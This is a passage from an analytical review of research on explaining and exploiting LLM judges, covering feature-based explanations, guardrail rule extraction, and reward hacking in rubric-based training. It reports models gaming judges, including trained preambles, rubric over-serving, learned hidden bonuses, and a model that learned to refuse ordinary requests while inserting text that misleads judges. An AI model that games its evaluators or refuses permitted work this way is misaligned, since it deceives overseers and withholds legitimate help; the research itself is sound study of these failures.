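1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. The result represents how the two answers differ, but the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, compresses this difference into 32 numbers, called features, and tries to reconstruct the original list from them. It may use only about four features per pair and must set the rest to zero.
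3. GPT-5.1 reads the five pairs with the largest values on a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to a judge's choices.

The limit of four features per pair is an average. The network keeps the 400 largest values in a batch of 100 pairs, so a pair whose answers differ in many ways can have more than four. The limit makes the features easier to name. If all 32 contributed a little to every pair, the five examples for one feature would differ in many ways at once, and the language model could easily name the wrong one.

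A feature's value can be positive or negative. For example, the value of one named feature, directly fulfilling a sensitive request instead of refusing, is positive if the first answer complies and the second refuses, and negative if the reverse is true.

The autoencoder doesn't use the judges' choices, so the same 32 features apply to all three judges and to people. This makes them easy to compare, but it also means the features describe how answers tend to differ, whether or not those differences affect any judge's choices.

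### How good a name has to be

To check a name, the researchers took 100 other pairs with large values on the feature. GPT-5-mini read the name and the two answers and picked the answer that fitted the name better, or neither. The researchers then used a permutation test, which shuffles the feature's values among the pairs many times and counts how often the shuffled values match the picks as well as the real ones do. A name passed if such matches were rare enough, after a correction for testing many features. Of the 32 names, 18 passed.

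This test is fairly easy to pass. With 32 tests, the corrected threshold is 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. If GPT-5-mini picked one of the two answers for every pair, about 67 correct picks out of 100 would be enough, compared with 50 expected from guessing. These pairs are also the clearest cases because their values are large. Movva and colleagues used a harder test, with 300 pairs chosen at random from those where the feature was not zero.

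A name can also be accurate and still mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that stressing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggested that these answers lost because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. From the name alone, a reader might conclude that the raters disliked environmentalism, but 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers therefore recommend treating a name as a prompt to look at the data.

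They also compared the features with reasons people had written for their choices, which were not given to the method. According to a language model, 60.4% of 5,000 such reasons matched at least one feature active on the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The same comparison with LLM judges would show whether their rationales mention the differences that predict their verdicts. Wedgwood and colleagues had both the judges and the features but did not make this comparison.

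### Readable features and predictive ones

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the sparse autoencoder with four other ways of getting 32 features. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings of the two answers differ most. Another was a larger autoencoder with 128 features, from which they kept the 32 that best predicted a given judge's choices. For the other two, they trained a neural network to predict the judge's choices from the question and both answers, then extracted features from the network's second-to-last layer using either PCA or an autoencoder.

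The table shows how many names passed the check and how well all 32 features together predicted each judge, measured by AUROC (0.5 is guessing).

| Source of the features | Names that passed | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer differences, PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Answer differences, autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Answer differences, larger autoencoder | 7 to 17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
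| Trained network, PCA | 0 to 4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Trained network, autoencoder | 4 to 6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

No method did well on both. For GPT-5.1, the most readable features beat guessing by 0.11 AUROC (0.61 − 0.50), about a third of the trained network's advantage of 0.31. For the other two judges, they had a little under half of the network's advantage. These figures overstate what a reader learns, because they use all 32 features, including the 14 whose names failed verification. The 18 features with verified names would probably predict less on their own.

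The paper attributes the gap to non-linearity, meaning that a judge's choices depend on combinations of differences that a weighted sum can't capture. That may be right, but the trained network also had the question as input and was trained on the judge's choices, while the autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct differences. The paper also describes the 80/20 splits for training the network and testing the features separately, and doesn't specify whether they are the same. If they differ, the network was trained on many of the test pairs, which would inflate its scores.

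Results for people suggest that neither the compression nor the missing question explains most of the gap. Movva and colleagues found that 32 features kept 84% of the full embeddings' advantage over guessing, and that embedding the question along with the answers did not help. Across their seven datasets, the features averaged an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same preferences. The gap is therefore about 0.09 for people, compared with 0.18 to 0.20 for the three LLM judges. If the larger gap isn't a side effect of how the researchers split the data, LLM judges follow regular patterns that short names describe poorly.

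These figures are not comparable with the 80% fidelity that Calderon and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. AUROC is a different measure, and Calderon and colleagues left out the pairs on which the order of the answers decided the verdict. Wedgwood and colleagues kept them. Because they assigned the order at random, a judge that looked only at content would pick the second answer half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it 61.2% of the time. Let *s* be the share of pairs in which a judge picks the second answer whichever one that is, and *f* the share in which it always picks the first:

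share of second answers picked = 1/2 + (s − f) / 2

For Claude, *s* − *f* is 22.4%, so position decided at least 22% of its verdicts, compared with a minimum of about 6% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini. No feature of the answers can predict these verdicts. However, verdicts decided by position do not explain why GPT-5.1 has the lowest scores in the table, because Claude has more of them and still scores higher.

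### Where the judges differ from people

The judges agreed with people on 68% to 70.5% of the pairs and with each other on about 82%. To find out what they disagreed with people about, the researchers estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays fixed:

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + β × D + γ × length difference)

*D* is 1 if the first answer has more of the feature and 0 if the second does. Suppose α is −0.2, β is 0.4 and the answers are equally long. The first answer wins with probability σ(0.2) ≈ 55% when it has more of the feature and σ(−0.2) ≈ 45% when the second answer does, so the effect is 10 percentage points.

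The judges differed most clearly from people on refusals. Complying with an inappropriate or harmful request, instead of refusing, helped an answer about 6 points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with people. Claude was also the only judge that marked answers down for expressing a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI.

The judges also differed from people in two ways that would be hard to guess in advance. All three judges favoured answers that focus on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people favoured answers that embrace flexibility and uncertainty. Judges and people both preferred talk of emotions and empathy to talk of personal growth and resilience, but people's preference was at least 7 points weaker.

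The paper's main text describes these effects as holding the other features constant, but the formula in its appendix controls only for length. If answers about measurable processes are also often better organised, the estimated effect of each feature includes some of the other's effect, as with the overlapping concepts in Calderon and colleagues' formulas.

The researchers also use a feature to explain self-preference. GPT-5.1 picked answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the pairs where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people did not, the feature for complying with harmful requests was active. They suggest this accounts for some of the difference, presumably because OpenAI's models refuse more of these requests and GPT-5.1 rewards refusals. But about four of the 32 features are active on each pair, so the average feature is active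 on about one pair in eight. We would need to know how often this feature is active across all pairs to tell whether a quarter is unusually high.

A second analysis covers 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments giving legal or academic advice, with GPT-5.1 as the only LLM judge. GPT-5.1 favoured formal, detailed comments and disfavoured ones that encouraged users to sue or install surveillance equipment. Reddit users favoured short, informal comments and, more surprisingly, replies from bots.

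These results need checking, because GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, when picking at random would give 50%. If the labels are right, GPT-5.1 preferred the less popular comment in about 70% of pairs. Reversed labels in the Reddit data would also produce this pattern. Correcting them would raise agreement to about 70%, the same as on the main dataset, and would mean that Reddit users disliked the bots. But Movva and colleagues also found that Reddit users favour informal language, which fits the labels as they are.

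### Explaining a single harmful verdict

Gajcin and colleagues studied two open-weight guardrails, Granite Guardian from IBM and Llama Guard from Meta. Their method has two parts. CLoVE, short for Contrastive Local Verifiable Explanations, explains one verdict at a time. It takes three steps to explain why a guardrail wrongly flagged the question about cutting the heads off fish:

1. A separate language model argues for each possible verdict and boils its arguments down to short concepts.
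2. A program called LIME finds the words that influenced the guardrail. It deletes random words from the question many times, records the guardrail's reactions and fits a simple formula to them. Here "cut off" pushes towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" push towards "harmless".
3. Another language model checks whether these words support each concept, and CLoVE drops the concepts that they don't support.

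The result is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry". The DESPITE half shows a developer what the guardrail gave too little weight. In this case, the developer might add an exception for cooking to the guardrail's instructions.

Only the second step involves the guardrail. LIME changes the text and records how the verdict changes, which gives evidence about which words affect it. The concepts are another model's suggestions about what those words mean. "Cut off" may have triggered the guardrail because it often appears in violent texts, and the guardrail may have no equivalent of "distressing imagery". The paper claims that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are enough to flip the outcome, but the procedure it describes doesn't test this by adding or removing a concept. That would require rewriting the question to keep the beheading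 but make it less distressing.

### Merging explanations into rules

GloVE, short for Global Verifiable Explanations, merges many of these explanations into rules as follows:

1. It sorts all the concepts by the verdict they support and links each BECAUSE concept to the DESPITE concepts from the same explanation.
2. It picks a group of similar concepts that support the same verdict, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
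3. A language model proposes several labels for the group.
4. A program called FactReasoner estimates how likely it is that each concept implies a label. GloVE keeps the label that the most concepts imply, merges those concepts under it and moves their links to the new label.
5. It repeats this with other groups, then turns each remaining concept and its links into a rule.

Suppose one group contains "cutting off heads", "stabbing" and "angry language", and the proposed label is "physical violence". The first two imply the label, so they merge under it. Angry language doesn't have to involve violence, so it stays separate. If "physical violence" inherits a link to "culinary context", the rule becomes "harmful IF physical violence DESPITE culinary context".

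GloVE applies a rule of this kind only if the text contains the IF concept and at least one DESPITE concept. The rule in the example would therefore not cover a plain request for help with stabbing someone, because the request contains no culinary context, even though it is the more obvious case. Only concepts without any links produce rules that apply unconditionally.

The researchers tested the fourth step by removing FactReasoner. On the AgentHarm dataset, the rules then matched 5% of Granite Guardian's verdicts, down from 88%, so unchecked labels can ruin the rules. On another dataset, HarmBench, the share rose from 93% to 100%.

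The paper also proves that merging preserves the links between concepts. This proof covers only how the rules relate to the individual explanations, so if CLoVE's explanation of why a guardrail flagged a question is wrong, GloVE will preserve the error.

### Fidelity by dataset

The table shows how often the rules matched each guardrail's verdicts. The comparison method, GELPE, finds the words that matter to individual verdicts and builds a decision tree from them.

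| Dataset | Granite Guardian, rules | Granite Guardian, words | Llama Guard, rules | Llama Guard, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

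The rules describe Granite Guardian much better than the words do. For Llama Guard, the words matched more verdicts on five of the seven datasets, and their simple average is slightly higher (80% against 78%). But their F1 scores, which fall when an explanation misses one of the two verdicts, were much lower than the rules' on BeaverTails, OpenAIMod and XSTest.

The rules' highest match rates are the least informative because they come from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which contain only harmful requests. A guardrail that works properly flags nearly all of these requests, so the rule "everything is harmful" would match its verdicts nearly every time. Datasets that mix harmful and harmless texts test the rules better. On four of these, BeaverTails, OpenAIMod, SafeRLHF and XSTest, the rules matched 57% to 84% of the verdicts.

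Some of these figures are also unstable. When the researchers reran the full method to compare it with a version without FactReasoner, its fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 74% instead of 83%.

### What readers learned from the rules

In the user study, people who read the rules predicted 60% of verdicts correctly, compared with 58% for those who read the word-based explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, but each person predicted verdicts on only 10 prompts from XSTest. If each group had nine people, each percentage comes from 90 predictions, and the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. The study could therefore have missed a substantial benefit from reading the rules.

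The study also had no comparison group that saw no explanation. People can often guess what a safety filter will object to, so participants might have scored 60% without one.

The rules' accuracy sets another limit. On XSTest, they matched 74% of Granite Guardian's verdicts and 60% of Llama Guard's, and someone who applied them perfectly could expect to do no better. A result of 60% might therefore mean that readers struggled with good rules or that they followed mediocre ones well. Gajcin and colleagues favour the first explanation and want to simplify the rules.

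People who read the rules rated their explanation higher on every measure of satisfaction, and the difference in usefulness was barely significant (p = 0.04). But satisfaction measures plausibility, and these readers were not measurably better at predicting what the guardrail would do.

### Rules that stay right when the judge goes wrong

The researchers also altered 100 texts from each of five datasets and measured the change in accuracy, meaning agreement with the datasets' own labels. In one kind of alteration, Llama 3.1 8B added unrelated content before and after the text. On OpenAIMod, this lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points but raised the rules' accuracy by 4.

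The paper counts this as a strength and calls the rules robust. It would be a strength if the rules were meant to replace Granite Guardian, but they are meant to describe it, and a good description of a judge should reproduce the judge's mistakes.

The paper does not report fidelity on the altered texts, but its accuracy figures imply a limit, which the following calculation derives. On the original texts, Granite Guardian was 1 point more accurate than the rules. After the alteration, the rules' lead is therefore:

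0.29 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.32

There are only two possible verdicts, so whenever the rules are right and the guardrail is wrong, they disagree. Let *a* be the share of texts on which only the rules are right and *b* the share on which only the guardrail is right:

rules' lead = a − b

disagreement = a + b ≥ a − b = 0.32

The rules and Granite Guardian must therefore disagree on at least 32% of the altered texts, compared with 17% of the originals, so fidelity falls from 83% to at most 68%.

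The bound is approximate because the numbers come from different samples. The 1-point difference was measured in the main evaluation, while the changes of 29 and 4 points come from the 100 sampled texts. With 17% disagreement, the difference in a random sample of 100 will usually be within about 8 points of the one in the main evaluation. That puts the bound roughly between 24% and 40%, and even the lower end is above 17%.

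The same calculation gives a sharper contrast on HarmBench. Unrelated content lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 18 points and the rules' accuracy by 1 point, so disagreement between them rose from 2% to at least 16%. A developer who relied on the original 98% agreement would have thought the rules described the guardrail almost perfectly.

The mismatch also appears when the judge becomes more accurate. In Gajcin and colleagues' tests, inserting punctuation into the OpenAIMod texts raised Granite Guardian's accuracy by 19 points, so it must have changed at least 19% of the verdicts. The rules' accuracy fell by 2 points, which implies that the rules and the judge disagree on at least 22% of these texts. Gajcin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simple typing errors hardly affect either the guardrails or the rules, because no accuracy fell by as much as 10 points.

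Some of the paper's other figures look wrong. For Llama Guard on HarmBench, the paper reports that the rules were 5 points more accurate than the guardrail but disagreed with it on only 3% of the texts, which is impossible if both figures come from the same texts. On XSTest, every reported change in accuracy is exactly zero for both guardrails and both sets of rules. These figures are not used in the calculations for Granite Guardian, but those calculations would be more convincing if the researchers had measured fidelity on the altered texts directly.

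The mismatch probably arises because the rules only mention concepts such as violence or a culinary context. Adding unrelated paragraphs does not remove the violence from a text, so the rules still apply, but the paragraphs affect Granite Guardian's judgement and no rule covers them. An explanation can therefore stop describing a judge when the judge errs, which is when a developer most needs it. Measuring fidelity on ordinary texts does not reveal this problem, because those texts rarely contain whatever triggers the error. The formulas fitted by Calderon and colleagues and by Wedgwood and colleagues could fail in the same way, and neither group measured fidelity on texts altered to mislead the judge.

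### Information inside the judge

All these explanations use only the texts a judge reads and the verdicts it gives. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) examined the activations of open-weight judges, the numbers a model computes while it reads. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a judge's activations which answer people had preferred.

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Much of this accuracy came from length, since picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. When the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on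 shuffled labels. The judges' activations evidently contained some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

The advantage was largest on tasks where length predicts the human label well, and it disappeared when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The probes were also trained on human labels, so they show what information a judge has, not which criteria it uses. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges use that information.

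Researchers came closer to identifying the criteria judges use by changing the activations of 41 judges and checking whether their verdicts changed. Switching off a few components that carry position bias reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random components reduced it by about 3%. Removing the direction in the activations that represents length eliminated the judges' length bias but did not bring their verdicts closer to people's.

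A common shortcut estimates each component's influence without switching it off, but its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with their ranking by actual effect. Correlational explanations can apparently identify the wrong cause whether they are built from a judge's internal components or from its behaviour. Testing components one by one requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot do it for GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

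## Judge scores that rise without better answers

Judge Hack evaluated answers only by the judges' choices. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 also measured answer quality separately, using human ratings, exact checks or a stronger judge.

A writer can exploit a judge by bypassing its criteria, for instance with text that misleads the judge about what it is assessing. A writer can also add so much of what the judge rewards that the answer doesn't improve or even gets worse. An explanation of the judge's criteria helps only with the second method, because a writer can bypass the criteria without knowing them.

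### Higher scores from the judge but not from people

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write preambles, which are instructions that another model reads before it answers a question. A judge, Command R+, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and training rewarded preambles that led to higher scores. The answering model did not change. The researchers then compared how it answered the MT-Bench questions with and without preambles. The table shows the results for Command R7B, except for the last row, which covers all three answering models. The human raters did not know which answers were written with a preamble.

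| Measure | Without preambles | With preambles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| Average human rating (1 to 10) | 6.22 | 6.24 |
| Human labels of "good" | 118 of 240 | 113 of 240 |
| Correct answers in maths and reasoning | 45.9% | 44.2% |

There are too few human ratings to rule out a small improvement. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.5. The ratings could have missed a gain of 0.3, but probably not one as large as the 0.64 rise in the judge's scores.

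The judge's scores rose most for maths and reasoning, even though it had reference answers for these questions. The answers with preambles had a clearer layout, with headings for each step, and the researchers suggest that the layout alone may explain the higher scores. If so, the preambles overdid something that is reasonable to reward, since clear structure helps readers when the content is right.

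The preambles also raised the scores that three other judges gave Command R7B by 0.3 to 0.5 points. They had less effect on the scores of stronger answering models, adding only 0.16 points for Llama 3.1 70B. They were hard to notice, since people who knew about the possible manipulations flagged 14% of answers with preambles, compared with 12% of ordinary ones.

Simpler tricks based on known biases worked much less well. Padding, invented citations and claims of majority support raised Command R+'s scores for Command R7B by at most 0.11 points, and all three lowered GPT-4o-mini's. A list of a judge's biases may therefore be a poor guide to exploiting it, but a program can find a working exploit using only the scores.

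### When the training judge and a stronger judge part ways

Developers increasingly train models on rubric scores. In this form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a judge decides which of the rubric's criteria each answer meets, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring ones. With weighted criteria, the reward is:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

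*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B this way on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, so developers rarely use such a judge for every answer in training.

On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's and Sonnet's scores rose together until about step 240 of 600, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%, while Sonnet's averaged 28.2% over the last 200 steps. Sonnet's score fell further on scientific questions, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at the end.

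Sonnet's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. If Sonnet were only stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they would not have moved in the opposite direction. Sonnet might have become less accurate as the answers changed, and no people rated the answers to check this. But the answers also suggest that quality did decline. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer reached the length limit.

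Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the apparent progress was false. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the training judge's decisions. Their exploitation rate covers only the criteria that the training judge has newly started to credit since the last check:

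exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The panel can make mistakes, but its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

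The training judges gave false credit in three ways, each about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, read something into the answer that it did not state, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as the other. Both judges used the rubric's criteria but applied them too generously, so a rationale that names the criterion would not reveal the error.

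### Meeting the rubric and getting worse

A judge that applies its rubric correctly can still reward bad answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model's medical answers from before and after its training with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the answers from after training on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the answers from before training on 78.4%.

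The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training (points) |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind, while the share for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Other rubrics probably have a similar imbalance, because listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong. In HealthBench, which doctors wrote, 76% of the weight is for content that should be present.

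This is the clearest case of over-serving. "The judge rewards completeness" would be a faithful explanation of these scores, and a writer who took it too far would produce this kind of answer. However, language models again rated the quality, and their lower ratings for long answers could reflect a bias. The researchers also trained only one model per condition.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) also found, in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, that as a model's total rubric score rises in training, its scores for some aspects of quality fall, because the model favours the aspects that many criteria cover.

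A model can also discover a preference that the rubric doesn't mention. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built one into the reward on purpose:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the bonus separately, so they could see exactly when the model, Qwen3 4B, started optimizing for it. This happened in six of eight runs, although nobody told the model about the bonus.

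On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and to 43.2 with a bonus for a certain tone, less than half the gain from training without a bonus.

The model began to exploit the bonus for a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have that feature. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones and below 1 if it is less common. In the two runs with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, the model began to exploit the bonus after 460 to 480 steps. With ratios of 0.91 to 1.09, it took 68 to 116 steps. The proposed explanation is that training strengthens whatever good answers have in common, so the model produces the feature and collects the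 bonus more often. This makes sense, but six runs are too few to establish a rule.

### Bypassing the criteria

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng and colleagues reported that "null models", whose answers have no relevant content, reached high win rates on benchmarks scored by LLM judges. One of these benchmarks, Arena-Hard, has since released a second version that uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4 and can report scores corrected for style.

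These changes have not solved the problem, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then trained other models to get high scores from those judges. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the results resembled those of Yang and colleagues: the training judge's scores rose to nearly the maximum, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose and then fell. Using a larger training judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

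With small judges that reasoned before scoring, GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising too, but the answers were not better. A Llama 3.1 8B model had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled judges into approving of the refusal, and it did so in all 100 answers the researchers inspected. Changing GPT-OSS-120B's prompt to guard against this behaviour did not help.

The same strategy also worked against GPT-4.1 as a judge. On the creative writing part of the new Arena-Hard, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored close to OpenAI's o3 on both parts of the benchmark, even with the correction for style.

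Agreement with a stronger judge on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. A 14B judge without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more than a 4B judge with reasoning (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect). The result also means that in the other training experiments, a rise in a stronger judge's score is only weak evidence that the answers got better, though a fall is fairly good evidence that they got worse.

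### How vulnerable different judges are

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, June 2025) compares 15 manipulations using a test called RobustJudge. The test covers eight tasks in translation, summarization, programming, mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and a later revision includes GPT-5. The researchers applied the manipulations to deliberately poor answers, which they had checked by hand. Eight of the manipulations make the same change to every answer, and seven search automatically for a change that works.

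For judges that score one answer at a time, the researchers subtracted any change in the answer's quality, as measured by an automatic metric or an exact check:

adjusted rise = 0.1 × (change in the judge's score) − (change in quality)

The factor of 0.1 puts the judge's score, which runs to 10, on the same scale as the quality measure, which runs to 1. A manipulation succeeds if the adjusted rise is above zero, which is a lenient test. For example, if a manipulation lowers an answer's quality from 0.40 to 0.35 and the judge's score stays at 3, the adjusted rise is 0.05, so the manipulation counts as a success even though the score didn't change.

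The average rise is therefore more informative than the success rate. These are the averages over seven manipulations for three of the ten judges in one comparison:

| Judge | Success rate | Average adjusted rise |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 13B | 62% | 0.170 |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.118 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 0.256 |

The scores GPT-5 gave rose on average by the equivalent of about 1.2 points out of 10, and those GPT-OSS-120B gave rose by about 2.6. GPT-4o had the smallest average rise of the ten judges. Neither reasoning ability nor special training as a judge consistently protected against these rises. GPT-OSS-120B's poor result matters because Liu and colleagues used it as their standard of quality, and Mahmoud and colleagues used it as their stronger training judge.

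In pairwise comparisons, the judge had to choose between the poor answer and a good reference answer. Under the most effective manipulation, which combines several simpler ones, four judges failed to pick the reference 51% of the time on translations. Some of these failures may come from position bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would fail 50% of the time without any manipulation.

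The failure rate depended heavily on the task. Averaged over three manipulations and four judges, it was 62% to 74% for summaries and code generation but 28% to 31% for mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where correctness is less a matter of opinion. It also varied widely between judges on mathematics, from 7% for Qwen2.5 7B to 60% for Mistral 7B.

Li and colleagues also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud, on a single flawed answer. Standard manipulations barely changed the answer's score, and an automatic search guided by the scores did not raise it reliably. When the researchers also added irrelevant text, the average score across accuracy, fluency and other criteria varied between about 3 and 8. It rose and fell as the text grew, so this case is stronger evidence that the service is unstable than that anyone can reliably cheat it.

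RobustJudge did not test manipulations designed to get past a particular defence, so its results may understate what a determined attacker could do. Research on attacks against judges is also still thin. For their survey of judges and security, Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works and selected 45, which they sorted into five groups. Only one of those groups covers attacks on judges.

### What defences achieve

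On translations, about 60% of attempts to manipulate undefended judges succeeded by the same lenient standard. The next table shows how much eight defences reduced that rate and how well they preserved normal judging. For the filters and the detector, the last column is the share of honest answers they let through. For the other defences, it measures how close honest answers' scores stayed to their original scores.

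| Defence | Manipulations that still succeed | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into unusual tokens | 17% | 30% |
| Perplexity filter on short passages | 22% | 40% |
| Language model as detector | 27% | 67% |
| Perplexity filter on the whole answer | 28% | 43% |
| Four ways of structuring or adding to the prompt | 60% to 64% | 84% to 93% |

None of the defences stops many manipulations without also disrupting honest judging. Even the detector, which has the best balance, rejects a third of honest answers. Filters also miss manipulations that leave no odd text. In the experiment by Alazraki and colleagues, a perplexity filter caught 96% of answers with a conspicuous added phrase but only 10% of those written with trained preambles.

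Changing the judge's whole prompt template can have a larger effect. With one manipulation, Mistral 7B failed 37.5% of the time with a simple template and 96% of the time with Arena-Hard's. Li and colleagues started with Arena-Hard's template and replaced one component at a time, keeping the versions that made OpenChat 3.5 hardest to manipulate. The final template instructs the judge to write its own translation first, compare both answers with it, correct any errors and explain its preference before stating it.

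| Judge | Simple template | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | New template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 62% | 44% | 18% |

These are average failure rates over three manipulations. The new template helped Qwen and Mistral considerably. The paper claims that it consistently beats the others, but this is wrong for OpenChat, the judge the researchers used to develop it. They tested the template only on translation, with small judges. Proof-Before-Preference also has the judge work through evidence before giving a verdict, but its tests used fixed changes to labels and style, not answers from a model trained to exploit it.

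Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. Leaving out half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score over the last 200 steps from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. If two criteria measure the same thing, dropping each with probability one half removes both only a quarter of the time, so the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together, which worked better.

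Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary training run at its peak would have given 31.2% and 67.5%, better than dropout's late averages, although choosing the peak in hindsight slightly inflates these figures. The peak is hard to identify during training because the training judge's score keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no stronger judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it finds them with and without the rubric:

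gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

As the gap approaches zero, the model writes much the same with or without the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. Because the panel also used the rubric, the signal can show when a model stops getting better at meeting the criteria, but not whether the criteria are the right ones.

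Using a stronger training judge also reduced the loss of overall quality without eliminating it. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini, the loss, as rated without the rubric, fell from 2.3 points to 1.0 on medical questions and from 1.7 to 0.3 on scientific ones. Reducing the remaining loss requires a better rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts. Xia and colleagues infer missing criteria from overall preferences between answers, and report that this generally led to better answers in chat, science and medicine.

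## When tailoring an answer to a judge is exploitation, and what follows for using judges

Researchers have tested explanations of judges and have checked whether answers tailored to a judge got better, but rarely in the same study. The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | Explanation tested | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Independent check of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
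| Marioriyad and colleagues | The judge's rationale | Labels for an answer's author or date | Changed verdicts, mentions of the label | Not needed, since the answers stayed the same |
| *Faithful or Fabricated?* | The judge's rationale | Labels, padding, tone | Changes in verdicts and wording | Two people checked samples of the unaltered pairs |
| Feuer and colleagues | The judge's scores on each criterion | Nothing | How well the scores predict the verdict | None |
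| Arunkumar | Models' explanations of decisions made by fixed rules | The facts cited as reasons | Whether the decision could change | Exact, from the rules |
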